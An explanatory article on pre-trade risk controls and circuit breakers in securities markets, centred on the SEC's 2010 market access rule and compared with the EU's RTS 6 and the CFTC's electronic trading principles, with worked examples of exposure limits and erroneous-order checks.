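# Pre-trade risk controls and circuit breakers in place of human review

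## How orders reach an exchange without anyone reading them

Pre-trade risk controls and circuit breakers are automated limits on trading in stocks and other securities. A pre-trade control checks an order before it goes to the market and rejects it if it fails. A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. Brokers, exchanges and regulators built both because software now sends most orders, faster than a person could read them. The main American rule on pre-trade controls is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, adopted it in November 2010.

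Stock trading therefore has a long record of software acting at scale without a person approving each action. AI systems whose output takes effect without human review are in the same situation, so that record is relevant to whether fixed limits can keep them within bounds.

### From an instruction to a trade

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a quantity of a security. *Types of Orders*, an SEC guide for investors, defines a market order as one that executes immediately but with no guarantee of price, and a limit order as one that executes only at a stated price or better. Investors send both kinds to the market through a broker-dealer, a registered firm that trades securities for customers or for itself.

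An exchange collects orders and matches buyers with sellers. The best bid is the highest price any buyer will currently pay, and the best offer, or ask, is the lowest price any seller will accept. If the best bid for a stock is $9.99 and the best offer is $10.00, a small market order to buy will normally trade at $10.00. An order priced far from the best bid and offer is probably a mistake, and a program can detect that as easily as a person can.

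FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025) follows an order to buy 25 shares of an invented company through a mobile app. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the body through which American broker-dealers regulate themselves.) The brokerage firm reviews the order against the law and its own policies. It then fills the order itself or sends it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue that is not an exchange) or a wholesale broker-dealer, which often trades from its own inventory. The customer receives an electronic confirmation of 25 shares at $10 each. FINRA says the whole process is "usually automated", so a program usually does the review.

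Large orders take a longer route. A pension fund that wants 200,000 shares would push the price up if it tried to buy them all at once, so it uses an execution algorithm. According to SEC staff (2014), such an algorithm slices a large order into many small ones and feeds them into the market over time. The large order is called the parent order and the small ones are called child orders. In the process Beason and Wahal (2020) describe, an asset manager's order management system merges the orders of several funds into one block and runs a compliance check. The block then moves to a second system, which passes it to one or more brokers, and an algorithm takes over at each broker. The last human decision is normally which algorithm to use and with what settings.

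Beason and Wahal's data come from one large provider of such algorithms, with 961 clients between 2012 and 2016. The clients' 2.3 million parent orders became 300 million child orders, or about 130 for each parent. If the sample covers every trading day of those five years, the provider sent about 240,000 child orders a day. All the child orders together had a face value of $2.1 trillion, compared with the $675 billion that clients wanted to trade, presumably because the algorithms cancel many child orders and re-enter them at a new price.

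A parent order may take minutes or a whole day to complete, but its child orders move much faster. In the release adopting the market access rule, the SEC (2010) described firms routing orders in milliseconds or even microseconds (thousandths or millionths of a second) and trading systems that respond in under one millisecond. Many orders do not come from an investor's instruction. High-frequency trading firms run programs that generate orders for their own accounts, and the SEC cited an estimate that such trading made up more than half of US stock volume.

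### Whose name is on the order

In effect, only registered broker-dealers can be members of a US exchange, so every order arrives under a member's code, called a market participant identifier. The broker-dealer is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier. Market access is the ability to send orders to an exchange or similar venue under such an identifier.

By 2010, brokers had several ways to share their exchange access with customers. Under direct market access, customers create orders with their own technology and send them through the broker's systems to the exchange. Under sponsored access, orders bypass the broker's systems and go straight to the exchange through a dedicated port, as the SEC (2010) explained when it proposed the rule. A technology vendor sometimes checked these orders on the way. Traders called the access "unfiltered" or "naked" when orders reached the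 exchange under the broker's identifier without any person or program checking them first.

Customers wanted to send orders without checks mainly for speed, because each check takes time. In *Statement at SEC Open Meeting*, Mary Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, put the gain to a high-frequency trader at a fraction of a second. She compared the practice to lending a car to a friend who has no licence and letting him drive it alone. Customers could also keep their strategies confidential, and firms that pooled their orders under one identifier could qualify for an exchange's volume discounts.

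Nobody knew precisely how common unfiltered access was. The most widely quoted figure was 38 percent of average daily US stock volume, which the SEC took from press accounts of a report by the consultancy Aite Group. Lime Brokerage, which wrote to the SEC several times on the subject, put it between 10 and 38 percent. Estimates for sponsored access as a whole varied just as much. Aite put it at half of all volume, while a Nasdaq executive put it at over 15 percent on his own exchange. Even at the lowest estimate, brokers were responsible for a large flow of orders that they had no means of stopping in advance.

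The SEC believed that some brokers relied only on their customers' assurances that suitable controls existed, and a broker might not know what trading was going on under its own identifier. Lime Brokerage (2008) had complained that this left the legally required pre-trade checks to a customer outside the SEC's normal jurisdiction, "if they are done at all". Lime sold electronic access itself, so it had a commercial interest in restricting unfiltered access. Angel, Harris and Spatt shared its concern. In *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by the trading firm Knight Capital, they saw a systemic risk in thinly capitalised brokers letting electronic traders use their name without adequate real-time controls, and they supported the SEC's proposal.

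The final rule ended unfiltered access by requiring automated checks before any electronic order is sent to an exchange or alternative trading system. The rule remains in force, and the *Market Access Rule* chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report still lists firms that had not set reasonable limits on orders.

### Two minutes and $720 million

To show what an unchecked algorithm could do, the SEC worked through an example. Suppose that an algorithm malfunctions and sends the same order again and again, at 1,000 orders a second. Each order is for 300 shares at an average price of $20, which makes $6,000. If two minutes pass before anyone detects the fault, the algorithm will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. As a formula:

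value of orders entered = rate × size × price × delay

$720 million = 1,000 per second × 300 shares × $20 × 120 seconds

Two minutes is quick for a person who has to notice that something is wrong, find out what it is and decide to act, but an algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second will send 120,000 in that time. Having people read the orders before they go out is also impractical. If each order took three seconds to read, a firm would need 3,000 reviewers to keep up with that one algorithm.

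The SEC's order rate is on the high side of the evidence it cites. In a letter cited by the SEC, Lime Brokerage (2009) wrote of hundreds of orders a second and used 100 in its calculation. At that rate, with the SEC's order size and price, two minutes yields 12,000 orders worth $72 million. The SEC's two minutes cover only the time to detect a problem. Lime's started when a broker became aware of the problem and ended when the broker had found the order on Nasdaq's website and could cancel it by hand, and Lime thought five minutes more realistic. In practice a broker faces both delays, so the SEC's example is less extreme than its order rate suggests.

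The $720 million is the value of the orders entered, not a loss. Many of the orders might never be filled, and the firm could resell what it had bought by mistake, at a better or worse price. Real losses in the same period were more modest. In 2009, for example, Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it went far beyond its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest did not respond in time, and the trading went on until the close. People had the information they needed and hours to use it, which suggests that a faster warning alone would not have solved the problem.

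An automated ceiling removes the delay from the formula. If a program adds up the value of the orders entered and rejects any order that would take the total past $10 million, the SEC's runaway algorithm reaches the ceiling in less than two seconds, and the total stays there whether a person looks at the screen after two minutes or much later. The protection depends on the ceiling someone chooses, since the same program with a ceiling of $1 billion would let the entire $720 million through.

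### What a reader of orders would do

Suppose that a firm could, after all, put a competent person in front of each order. That person might do three rather different things.

One reason to review orders before they reach an exchange is to catch slips. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen. The exchange's rules did not allow Mizuho to cancel the resulting trade, and the firm took a heavy loss. Anybody who knew the stock would have spotted the error, and the SEC argued that an automated check against the current quote would have stopped the order. Such slips were common. Nasdaq granted about 4,000 requests to cancel erroneous trades in 2008 and about 1,600 in 2009.

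A reviewer might also judge whether the trade is wise. An order with a sensible price and an ordinary size can still be a bad idea, because the investor has misread the company or already owns too much of it. Judging that requires knowing the investor's purposes and having some view about the investment. A ceiling on a customer's exposure limits how much the customer can lose on a bad trade, but it doesn't stop bad trades that fall below the ceiling.

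Detecting improper intent is even harder, because the evidence seldom lies in one order. A wash sale, in which a trader in effect buys from himself to give an impression of activity, consists of two orders that each look normal. Marking the close, which means trading in the last moments of the day to move the closing price, depends on timing and motive. The SEC treated this work separately from pre-trade checks. Firms must ensure that their surveillance staff receive reports of executed trades immediately, but the staff may look for manipulation and fraud later, in whatever time the circumstances warrant.

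The market access rule requires automated checks but does not describe them as replacing a human reviewer. Calling them a substitute for human review is an interpretation, and it does not fit the history of unfiltered access. Before the checks, orders sent that way had no reviewer, only a customer's promise or no safeguard at all.

The way SEC staff apply the rule gives the interpretation some support. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the staff's views and do not bind the Commission, a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand may rely on manual checks. Once any electronic system helps to execute the order, the checks must be automated, even if people negotiated the trade face to face. For catching slips, automated checks therefore come close to replacing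 human review, but the staff's position does not settle whether they can replace human judgment about an order's wisdom or intent.

### The layers of limits

Checks at the broker are the innermost of several layers of control. The SEC and the exchanges added others partly in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US markets fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered. Checks and kill switches act on a known participant, whereas price bands and halts respond to prices alone, so they also block trades by people who have done nothing wrong.

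| Layer | Where it operates | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | At the broker-dealer, before the order leaves | An order that breaks a preset limit |
| Kill switch | At the broker-dealer or the exchange | All open and new orders from one participant |
| Price band and trading pause (in the US, limit up-limit down) | Across the trading venues for one stock | Trades in that stock outside a range around its recent average price; if the pressure persists, all trading in it for a few minutes |
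| Market-wide halt | Across all US stock exchanges | All stock trading, after a large fall in an index |

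## The checks a broker must run before an order is sent

A pre-trade check is the broker's last chance to stop an order without relying on the exchange. Once the order reaches an exchange, it may execute almost immediately, and the broker can only request a cancellation, which may arrive too late.

Paragraph (c) of the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) divides the checks into two groups. The financial controls cap total exposure and block orders that look like mistakes. The regulatory controls block orders that would break a legal condition or that involve a security the customer is not allowed to trade, and they keep unauthorised people off the trading systems. The regulatory group also includes a duty to send surveillance staff immediate trade reports, although this does not block orders.

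The rule applies to orders that people type and orders that programs generate, whether the broker is trading for itself or for customers. In 2014 SEC staff confirmed that it also applies to quotes from market makers, firms that continuously post prices at which they will buy and sell. It covers stocks, options and debt securities, but not futures contracts.

When an order fails a check, the broker's system must reject it before it reaches the exchange. Staff ruled out sending the order in a scrambled form that the exchange could not process, or sending it and immediately canceling it. In both cases the order still reaches the exchange, where it might trade before the cancellation arrives or cause operational trouble.

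### Counting exposure

The first check limits the running total of trades and open orders. The limit is called a credit threshold when it applies to a customer and a capital threshold when it applies to the broker's own trading. Where appropriate, the broker adds narrower limits for an industry sector or a single security. The program adds the value of each new order to the total and rejects the order if the result would exceed the limit.

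The total has to include orders entered, whether or not they have traded. Goldman Sachs proposed counting only executed trades, so that a broker would block new orders and cancel open ones after the customer's trades had passed the limit. The SEC refused because a fast algorithm can build up exposure before the count catches up. If execution reports reached the broker half a second late, the runaway algorithm in the SEC's example, which sends $6 million of orders a second, would send another $3 million in that time. Even with prompt reports, a customer could exceed the limit if many orders waiting on the exchange traded at the same moment.

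Counting every open order at full value overstates the risk. A market maker may post quotes in hundreds of stocks and trade on only a few of them. In Beason and Wahal's data, the child orders had a face value about three times what the clients wanted to trade. The SEC accepted this and let brokers discount open orders "to account for the likelihood of actual execution" if a reasonable risk model supports the discount. The broker must keep checking the model's accuracy and adjust the model when necessary.

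The SEC did not print a formula, but the test it described can be written like this:

filled exposure + (open orders × likelihood of execution) + new order ≤ limit

Filled exposure is the value of trades already made. If open orders have different likelihoods of being filled, the program discounts each one separately and adds up the results. As a precaution, it counts the new order at full value and applies a discount only once the order is waiting on the exchange.

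Suppose a customer has a limit of $1,000,000 and the broker's model assigns each of the customer's open orders a 25 percent chance of execution. All the orders are purchases, so none offsets another.

| New order | Value | Filled exposure | Open orders at 25% | Total with new order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares at $40 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | Sent, and fills at once |
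| 20,000 shares at $20 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $800,000 | Sent, and stays open |
| 8,000 shares at $50 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | Sent, and stays open |
| 9,000 shares at $50 | $450,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $1,050,000 | Rejected |

The fourth order is $50,000 too large. If the customer cancels the third order, $100,000 drops out of the total, and the fourth order can go through at $950,000.

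The method of counting determines which orders go out. Without any discount, the program would have rejected the third order, because $400,000 of trades, $400,000 of open orders and the new $400,000 order add up to $1,200,000, which is over the $1,000,000 limit. Under Goldman's proposal, all four orders would have gone out, because the customer had made only $400,000 of trades. If all four had then filled, the customer would have held $1,650,000 of stock, $650,000 over the limit.

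The discount can let a customer exceed its limit. After the third order, the customer has $400,000 of trades and $800,000 of open orders. If both open orders fill, its exposure is $1,200,000, which is over the limit even though every order passed the test. This is most likely when the market falls sharply, because buy orders priced below the market tend to fill together and an average likelihood of 25 percent is far too low. Regular checks on the model will probably catch a gradual change in a customer's trading, but they are less useful against a sudden fall.

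A discount also lets a runaway algorithm enter more orders before it reaches the limit. If the broker counts open orders at 10 percent of their value and none of them fill, the algorithm in the SEC's example takes about 17 seconds instead of two to reach a $10 million limit, and by then it has entered about $100 million of orders. The SEC suggested that brokers might want an early warning as a customer approaches its limit. A person could act on such a warning in an ordinary trading day, but probably not within 17 seconds.

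### One limit, five exchanges

A broker that connects a customer to several exchanges may check the customer's orders at each one separately, with no program that tracks the total. BIDS Trading, which runs an alternative trading system, asked whether a broker could set limits market by market. The SEC agreed, provided the separate limits add up to no more than the customer's overall limit. For example, if a customer has a $1,000,000 limit and access to five venues, the broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each. It may not raise the limit at one venue because the customer hasn't used the limit at another.

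In effect, the broker assumes at each venue that the customer has used up its limit everywhere else. The total therefore can't exceed $1,000,000, even if the five programs exchange no data. But the customer has less flexibility. An order for $300,000 at one exchange fails even if the customer has no other orders, although a single running total would have allowed it.

The exposure total also omits some of a customer's trading. According to SEC staff, only securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems must count against the limit. A customer with a $5 million limit can buy futures, or send a stock order to a wholesale dealer, and still have the full $5 million available. Staff expect the broker to consider the customer's activity in all markets when it sets the limit. But a customer that loses heavily on futures in the morning still has its full limit for stocks in the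 afternoon unless someone at the broker lowers it.

### Orders that look like mistakes

The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so the exposure test gives the same result for both. A limit on order size doesn't catch the error either, because two shares is a tiny order. Comparing the order's price with the current quote does catch it. The rule doesn't set a percentage for how far the price may differ from the quote, but if a broker allows 10 percent and the stock is trading at about $2, the program rejects any purchase priced above $2.20.

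This slip would probably do little harm, since the buyer would still pay the best price on offer but end up with too few shares. Price errors are far more dangerous when there are many of them. On 30 September 2008, a flood of erroneous orders from one market participant sent Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent, and many of the trades had to be cancelled. When a broker only forwards orders for an exchange to other exchanges with better prices, the rule exempts it from everything except this check, which the SEC considered too important to waive.

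A size check compares an order's share count or value with a maximum. Any sensible maximum would have stopped Mizuho's order to sell 610,000 shares, but it would not stop a runaway algorithm that sends many orders for 300 shares each at the market price. The rule therefore lets brokers apply price and size limits "over a short period of time" as well as to single orders. A program that totals the last second of orders would count 300,000 shares instead of the usual few thousand. Knight Capital's software failure in 2012 is the best-known case of ordinary-looking orders that were ruinous because there were so many of them.

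The rule also requires controls against duplicate orders. The simplest design compares each new order with the customer's recent ones and rejects it if the security, side, size and price all match within a short interval. But customers often repeat orders on purpose. An execution algorithm trading 200,000 shares may send the same 300-share order many times in an hour, and this check would block most of them.

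The New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to drop the requirement to check for duplicate orders, or to confirm that a broker could apply reasonable standards based on its customers' activity. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, feared that brokers would reject orders that were not duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to consider the type of customer, its trading patterns and its order history. It added that a check for a high-frequency trader might well be more tolerant than one for individual investors. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about false rejections, but it also means that the duplicate check is likely to be weakest for the customers whose software can repeat an order fastest. Brokers therefore have to rely more on the exposure total and on limits over short periods for those customers.

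The broker's system must reject an order that breaches any of these limits. Many firms also use warnings that a trader can dismiss, and in 2022 a trader at Citigroup dismissed a long list of them.

### Legal conditions and authorised users

The rule requires the broker's system to enforce legal requirements that can only be met before an order is entered. Several concern short sales, in which the seller sells shares it does not own and normally borrows them to deliver to the buyer. Under Regulation SHO, the SEC's rules on short selling, the broker must mark each sell order as long or short. Before a short sale, the broker must usually "locate" shares, meaning it must have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow them in time for delivery. The table shows what a program would need for the main requirements.

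| Condition | Data the program needs | When the order passes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sale mark | The order's mark and the seller's holdings | The mark fits the holdings |
| Locate | A record of shares available to borrow | A short sale has such a record |
| Trading halt | The current list of halted securities | The security is not on the list |
| Restricted security | A list of what the broker or customer may not trade | The security is not on the list |
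| Special order type | The order's terms and the exchange's rules for that type | The terms fit the rules |
| Intermarket sweep order, which trades on one exchange despite better prices on others | Quotes on the other exchanges and the sender's other orders | The sender is also sending orders to take the better prices |

An order that fails one of these conditions does not go out. Most of the checks are lookups with a yes or no answer, so they involve less guesswork than a test for duplicates. For example, a broker that is not qualified to trade options needs a program that blocks every options order, its own or a customer's. But a lookup depends on an accurate list. If the list of halted stocks is a few seconds old, an order in a newly halted stock will pass. For short sales, the broker may not hold the record of located shares. When the order comes from another registered broker, the broker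 with market access can usually rely on that firm to have located the shares.

The last preventive control limits access to the broker's trading systems to approved people and accounts. The SEC expects a broker to vet and approve every user, keep the systems physically secure and verify each user's identity. The systems compare the user's credentials with a list of approved users and refuse access if there is no match. This keeps out strangers and untrained staff, but it does not stop an approved trader whose software is faulty.

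### Valid orders that are unwise or manipulative

None of the checks tests whether a trade is a good idea. Suppose a customer with $100,000 of available credit orders $90,000 of stock in a company that is about to fail. The order's price is close to the market price, its size is normal, and no law forbids the purchase, so the order goes out.

The SEC came closest to this subject when it mentioned suitability and "know your customer" rules, which require brokers to learn about a customer's finances and objectives. It noted that a broker that only gives another broker's customers access to the market may not have that information, so it allowed the first broker to assign those duties, by written contract, to the broker that deals with the customer directly.

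Manipulative orders, such as the two sides of a wash sale, can pass just as easily. Suppose one person controls two accounts, and one bids for 500 shares at $20 while the other offers 500 at the same price. Each order is worth $10,000, the prices match the market, and a duplicate check doesn't flag the orders because they are on opposite sides. They trade with each other, and the public record shows a trade of 500 shares, though the same person still owns them. To detect this, someone has to connect both accounts to that person, and will probably want to know how often it has happened.

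The rule leaves that work to post-trade surveillance. The SEC expects the broker to be able to identify the customer behind each execution report. The reports also show the broker's actual exposure, which helps correct a total built partly on estimates. In its guidance on the rule, FINRA likewise refers to supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative trading patterns.

Surveillance can also be incomplete when a smaller broker's customers all trade through one combined account, known as an omnibus account, at the broker with market access. The larger broker sees only the combined trading, so it may be unable to tell that the same customer was on both sides of a trade. The SEC therefore allowed the larger broker to assign surveillance to the smaller one, as long as the larger broker immediately passes on the execution reports.

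Execution reports are also of limited use against spoofing, in which a trader enters orders intending to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Most of those orders never trade and so produce no execution report, which means staff need the order records, including cancellations, to find the pattern. The exposure test may make spoofing easier. A customer who cancels nearly every order has a history of very few executions, and a model based on that history would heavily discount the customer's open orders, leaving room under the exposure limit for more of them.

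SIFMA asked the SEC to confirm that a broker would not be liable for violations that depend on a customer's intent. The SEC did not give that assurance, replying that the rule created no new substantive duties but that brokers needed effective means of meeting their existing duties, including monitoring for manipulation. Brokers therefore remained responsible for considering intent, even though the checks that can stop an order do not cover it.

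### Complaints about delay, cost and vagueness

Every check takes time, and several commenters argued that the delay would harm the market as well as individual firms. Some small proprietary trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) had strategies that worked only with unfiltered access, meaning that their orders did not first pass through a broker's system. Other commenters predicted that small firms would leave the market and that liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price, would decline.

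The SEC conceded most of this. It expected longer delays, less liquidity and higher trading costs, and accepted that some small firms might have to cut back their algorithmic trading. It argued that ending unfiltered access justified these drawbacks, but this was a judgment, since it put no dollar figure on the delay or the lost liquidity. It also argued that the ban applied to every broker, large or small. That removes the advantage a broker could once gain by skipping the checks, but small firms are still at a disadvantage because large ones can afford faster systems and direct connections to the exchanges.

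The SEC estimated that the systems would cost an average of $51,000 per broker to set up and $47,300 a year to maintain. Commenters who gave figures put the cost between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC said its average was low because most brokers already had adequate controls. That explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the SEC estimated that even building a system from scratch would cost only about $270,000.

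The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, because the rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls but gives no numbers. Deutsche Bank worried that a broker might be found in violation for not setting finer limits by sector or security, when nobody had explained how fine they should be. Investment Technology Group, another broker, asked why such limits were needed if there was already an overall limit. The SEC replied that the wording gave brokers flexibility, and that a firm serving individual investors needed different limits from one serving high-frequency traders.

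The SEC is surely right that no one number would suit both firms. But without a set number, a broker can't be sure its limits are good enough until an examiner reviews them or an accident tests them. More than three years later, SEC staff still described the choice of a threshold as a matter of "reasonable business judgment". A broker should be prepared to show why it chose its threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, which at least rules out one so high that no order could reach it.

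### The European list

The European Union names its checks more specifically in Article 15 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. The regulation took effect in January 2018 and covers investment firms that use algorithmic trading. The United Kingdom kept the regulation in its own law when EU law ceased to apply there at the end of 2020, so the EU and the UK can now change their versions independently.

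As published in 2017, Article 15 requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set price limits, both for single orders and over a period of time. It also requires a maximum value and volume for each order, and a maximum number of messages, meaning instructions to enter, change or cancel an order. Firms must include every order they send in these calculations immediately, which is close to the SEC's requirement to count orders entered. The European wording allows price collars to cancel an order as well as block it, whereas SEC staff accept only a block.

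The message limit guards against a fault that may not show up in the exposure total. Suppose an algorithm enters and cancels the same order 1,000 times a second, each time for 100 shares at $20. Each cancellation takes the order out of the total, so the customer's exposure never rises above $2,000. But in two minutes the algorithm sends 240,000 messages, which may slow an exchange's systems. The American rule has no separate message limit, although SEC staff expect a market maker's controls to keep its system from entering excessive quotes by accident.

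Article 15 also requires a firm's system to shut down after it has applied the same strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation covers manipulation in a separate article on automated surveillance, much as the SEC separates the two tasks. The European list would have made it clearer to Deutsche Bank which controls to build. But it contains no amounts either, so an investment firm in Frankfurt, like a broker in New York, has to decide for itself what counts as an unusually large order.

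## Who sets the limits and who answers for them

People still use judgment in choosing those amounts, but they apply it to the limit instead of to each order. The SEC expects the broker to look into a customer's business, finances and trading patterns before setting a credit threshold, and to document the decision. The broker must keep checking whether the threshold is still appropriate and adjust it promptly if it is not.

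One decision about a client's limit covers many orders. The algorithm provider that Beason and Wahal studied sent about 312,000 child orders per client over five years. If a broker had reviewed each client's limit once a year, each review would have covered about 62,000 orders. A reviewer can spend a day on a customer's accounts, which would be hard to justify for one order of 300 shares. But a mistake in the limit affects every later order, and it may go unnoticed until one of those orders is badly wrong.

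### Direct and exclusive control

The market access rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of its checks. The SEC explained that the broker's own staff must be able to monitor the checks in real time, and that only they may decide to change them. A hedge fund that reaches its credit limit at noon can ask the broker for a higher one, but neither the fund nor the company that supplied the software can raise it. The SEC wanted to end the practice of leaving the checks to customers or vendors, since a customer in charge of its own checks would, in effect, be "policing itself".

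The broker may buy its risk-control software from a technology company, an exchange or another broker, and let the supplier host and maintain it. It may let the supplier change a limit if it gives a specific instruction each time. But the supplier must be independent of the broker's customer, and a close business relationship between the two can disqualify the supplier even if neither owns the other. The broker also has to investigate whether the system works rather than take the supplier's word for it, even if the supplier is an exchange.

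The SEC refused to let brokers rely on their customers' own systems, though it accepted that some customers had sophisticated technology. Some commenters had wanted brokers to have this option. One argued that customers' systems could be as effective as an independent supplier's, and that a broker's slower checks might put customers at a disadvantage to the broker's own traders. Another suggested that the broker buy the customer's system and lock the customer out of it. Customers may add stricter limits of their own on top of the broker's.

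The refusal has a drawback, because a trading firm probably understands its strategies better than its broker does. But the check is meant to catch failures in the firm's software, and if the same people wrote the algorithm and the check, one misunderstanding could easily end up in both.

The rule has one narrow exception, which lets a broker assign duties such as surveillance to another registered broker closer to the final customer. The first broker must still keep control of the exposure limits and the checks for erroneous orders. A hedge fund can't take over any of the controls, however capable it is.

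Before assigning a control to another firm, a broker with market access must investigate that firm and sign a contract that sets out what each will do. The broker must then review the firm's work regularly and end the arrangement if necessary. If the control fails, the broker is still responsible.

One commenter objected that a broker can't sensibly supervise people with whom it has no direct relationship. The New York Stock Exchange took the opposite view on practical grounds, arguing that an exchange needs one firm to hold responsible for each order and can't first work out who was behind it and whether that person was a registered broker. The SEC agreed with the exchange. Regulators therefore always know which firm to charge, although that firm may not have made the original mistake.

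### The annual review and the chief executive's certification

The broker must review its market access business at least once a year to make sure that the controls are effective. It must follow written procedures and document the review. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificate in its records, where examiners can inspect it.

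Some commenters told the SEC that these duties would be expensive and would take supervisors away from other work. Others proposed that the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm sign instead of the chief executive, and they probably do know the controls better. The SEC replied that the risks called for the most senior management, and that the certificate would make business and compliance staff deal with each other. That is a fair point, because a compliance officer who wants a lower limit may have to overrule a trading desk that brings in revenue, and the chief executive has authority over both.

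A chief executive who signs a certification still depends on what staff have tested and reported. The signature can also be a formality, and the SEC found Knight Capital's certification defective.

### Brokers or exchanges

In 2010 several commenters argued that exchanges were better placed than brokers to run some of the checks, particularly those for erroneous orders, trading halts and special order types. An exchange would treat all orders alike, and the work would fall more evenly on everyone who benefits from trading. Brokers also learn of a trading halt later than the exchange that imposes it.

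The SEC decided that brokers should be responsible "in the first instance". Exchanges could add their own checks, and brokers could use an exchange's tools as long as they controlled the settings and had investigated how the tools worked. For exposure limits, the SEC had a much stronger case, because an exchange receives only the orders sent to it and can't tell when a customer has used up its limit elsewhere. For halts and price checks, the commenters' argument was stronger, and the SEC's decision lets both the broker and the exchange check the same order.

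### Detailed rules or principles

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures contracts, which the market access rule does not cover. It spent years deciding who should check futures orders and how detailed the requirements should be. Its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) describes how the first attempt failed.

The CFTC published the proposal, known as Regulation AT, on 17 December 2015. It would have required pre-trade controls at the trading firm, its futures broker and the exchange. Critics called the rules too prescriptive and objected to the three layers of checks. They also objected to requiring trading firms to register with the CFTC even if they held no customer money, and to hand over their source code without a subpoena. A revised version of 25 November 2016 cut the layers to two, but critics still found it too prescriptive and said the benefits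 didn't justify the cost.

The CFTC voted three to two to withdraw the proposal on 25 June 2020 and published the withdrawal on 15 July, according to *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Heath Tarbert, then chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than 50 percent. He also thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did.

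Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who voted against withdrawal, cited a counterexample from September and October 2019, when the volume of data from activity in Eurodollar futures, a type of interest-rate contract, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam said that requiring pre-trade controls, including message limits, could well have prevented the episode. If he was right, at least one item on the 2015 list was still useful in 2019.

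The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) took effect on 11 January 2021, and exchanges had until 12 July to comply. An exchange must have rules for its participants that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. It must run pre-trade controls on all electronic orders and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. It complies if its measures are "reasonably designed" for the purpose.

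| Rule | Who must run the checks | How much detail |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule (2010) | The broker with market access | Kinds of check, but no amounts |
| Regulation AT, first version (2015, withdrawn) | Certain trading firms, futures brokers and exchanges | Detailed requirements for the types of control |
| Regulation AT, revised (2016, withdrawn) | The trading firm or its futures broker, and the exchange | Detailed requirements, with changes |
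| CFTC risk principles (2021) | The exchange | Three general duties |

The CFTC placed the duty on exchanges, whereas the SEC had placed it on brokers. The CFTC reasoned that controls would be most effective at the exchanges because trading takes place on their systems.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the principles too imprecise to enforce. Like other critics, it argued that exchanges and public regulators have different incentives. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy said competition among exchanges for new products could lead to lax controls. The CFTC replied that it would examine the exchanges and that they already had a duty to minimise conflicts of interest. It also cited its 2019 case against the Options Clearing Corporation, a clearing house, for breaking similarly general principles. That case shows the CFTC can enforce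 a principle, but it concerned margin, credit exposure and information security, not checks on orders.

Both supporters and critics expected the principles to change little. Brian Quintenz, a commissioner who voted for the proposal, said that it codified what exchanges already did, and Behnam criticized it for the same reason. Better Markets and two large exchange operators, CME and ICE, called the principles redundant. The CFTC replied that its older rules did not fully address problems such as excessive messages.

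The argument over detail was mostly about which controls should exist. A detailed list might have forced an exchange or a futures broker to build a message limit, but a firm could still have set it so high that it never blocked anything.

### What examiners still find

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA describes firms whose capital, credit and order limits were unreasonable for their type of business. Some firms had no record of why they had chosen a limit. Others had no adequate procedure for raising limits during the day, so nobody had to approve or justify the change, or make sure the limit went back down.

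A temporary increase in a customer's limit can easily become permanent. Suppose a customer with a $5 million limit needs $20 million on Monday for one large trade, and the broker agrees. If nobody lowers the limit afterward, a faulty algorithm on Thursday can run up four times the exposure the broker originally thought safe.

Other firms relied on several separate systems and never combined the results. FINRA gives the example of a customer that sends excessive messages through different connections, none of which looks alarming by itself. Some firms also had no list of the systems and limits covered by their annual review, so it is unclear what their chief executives were certifying.

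FINRA's 2025 report contains nearly the same findings. In 2025 FINRA criticised firms for letting alternative trading systems set the limits on their fixed-income orders, and in 2026 it extended the criticism to exchanges and to orders in general. FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each problem, so the two reports show that the failings persist but not whether they are becoming more or less common.

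A 2026 settlement provides an example of an unreasonable limit. TD Securities (USA) agreed to pay $85,000 to the exchange Nasdaq Texas, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. The failings began at Cowen, a broker that later merged into TD Securities, and lasted from November 2021 to April 2026. The firm had set one limit on order size at 500 percent of a stock's average daily volume over the previous 20 days and later reduced it to 30 percent, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*.

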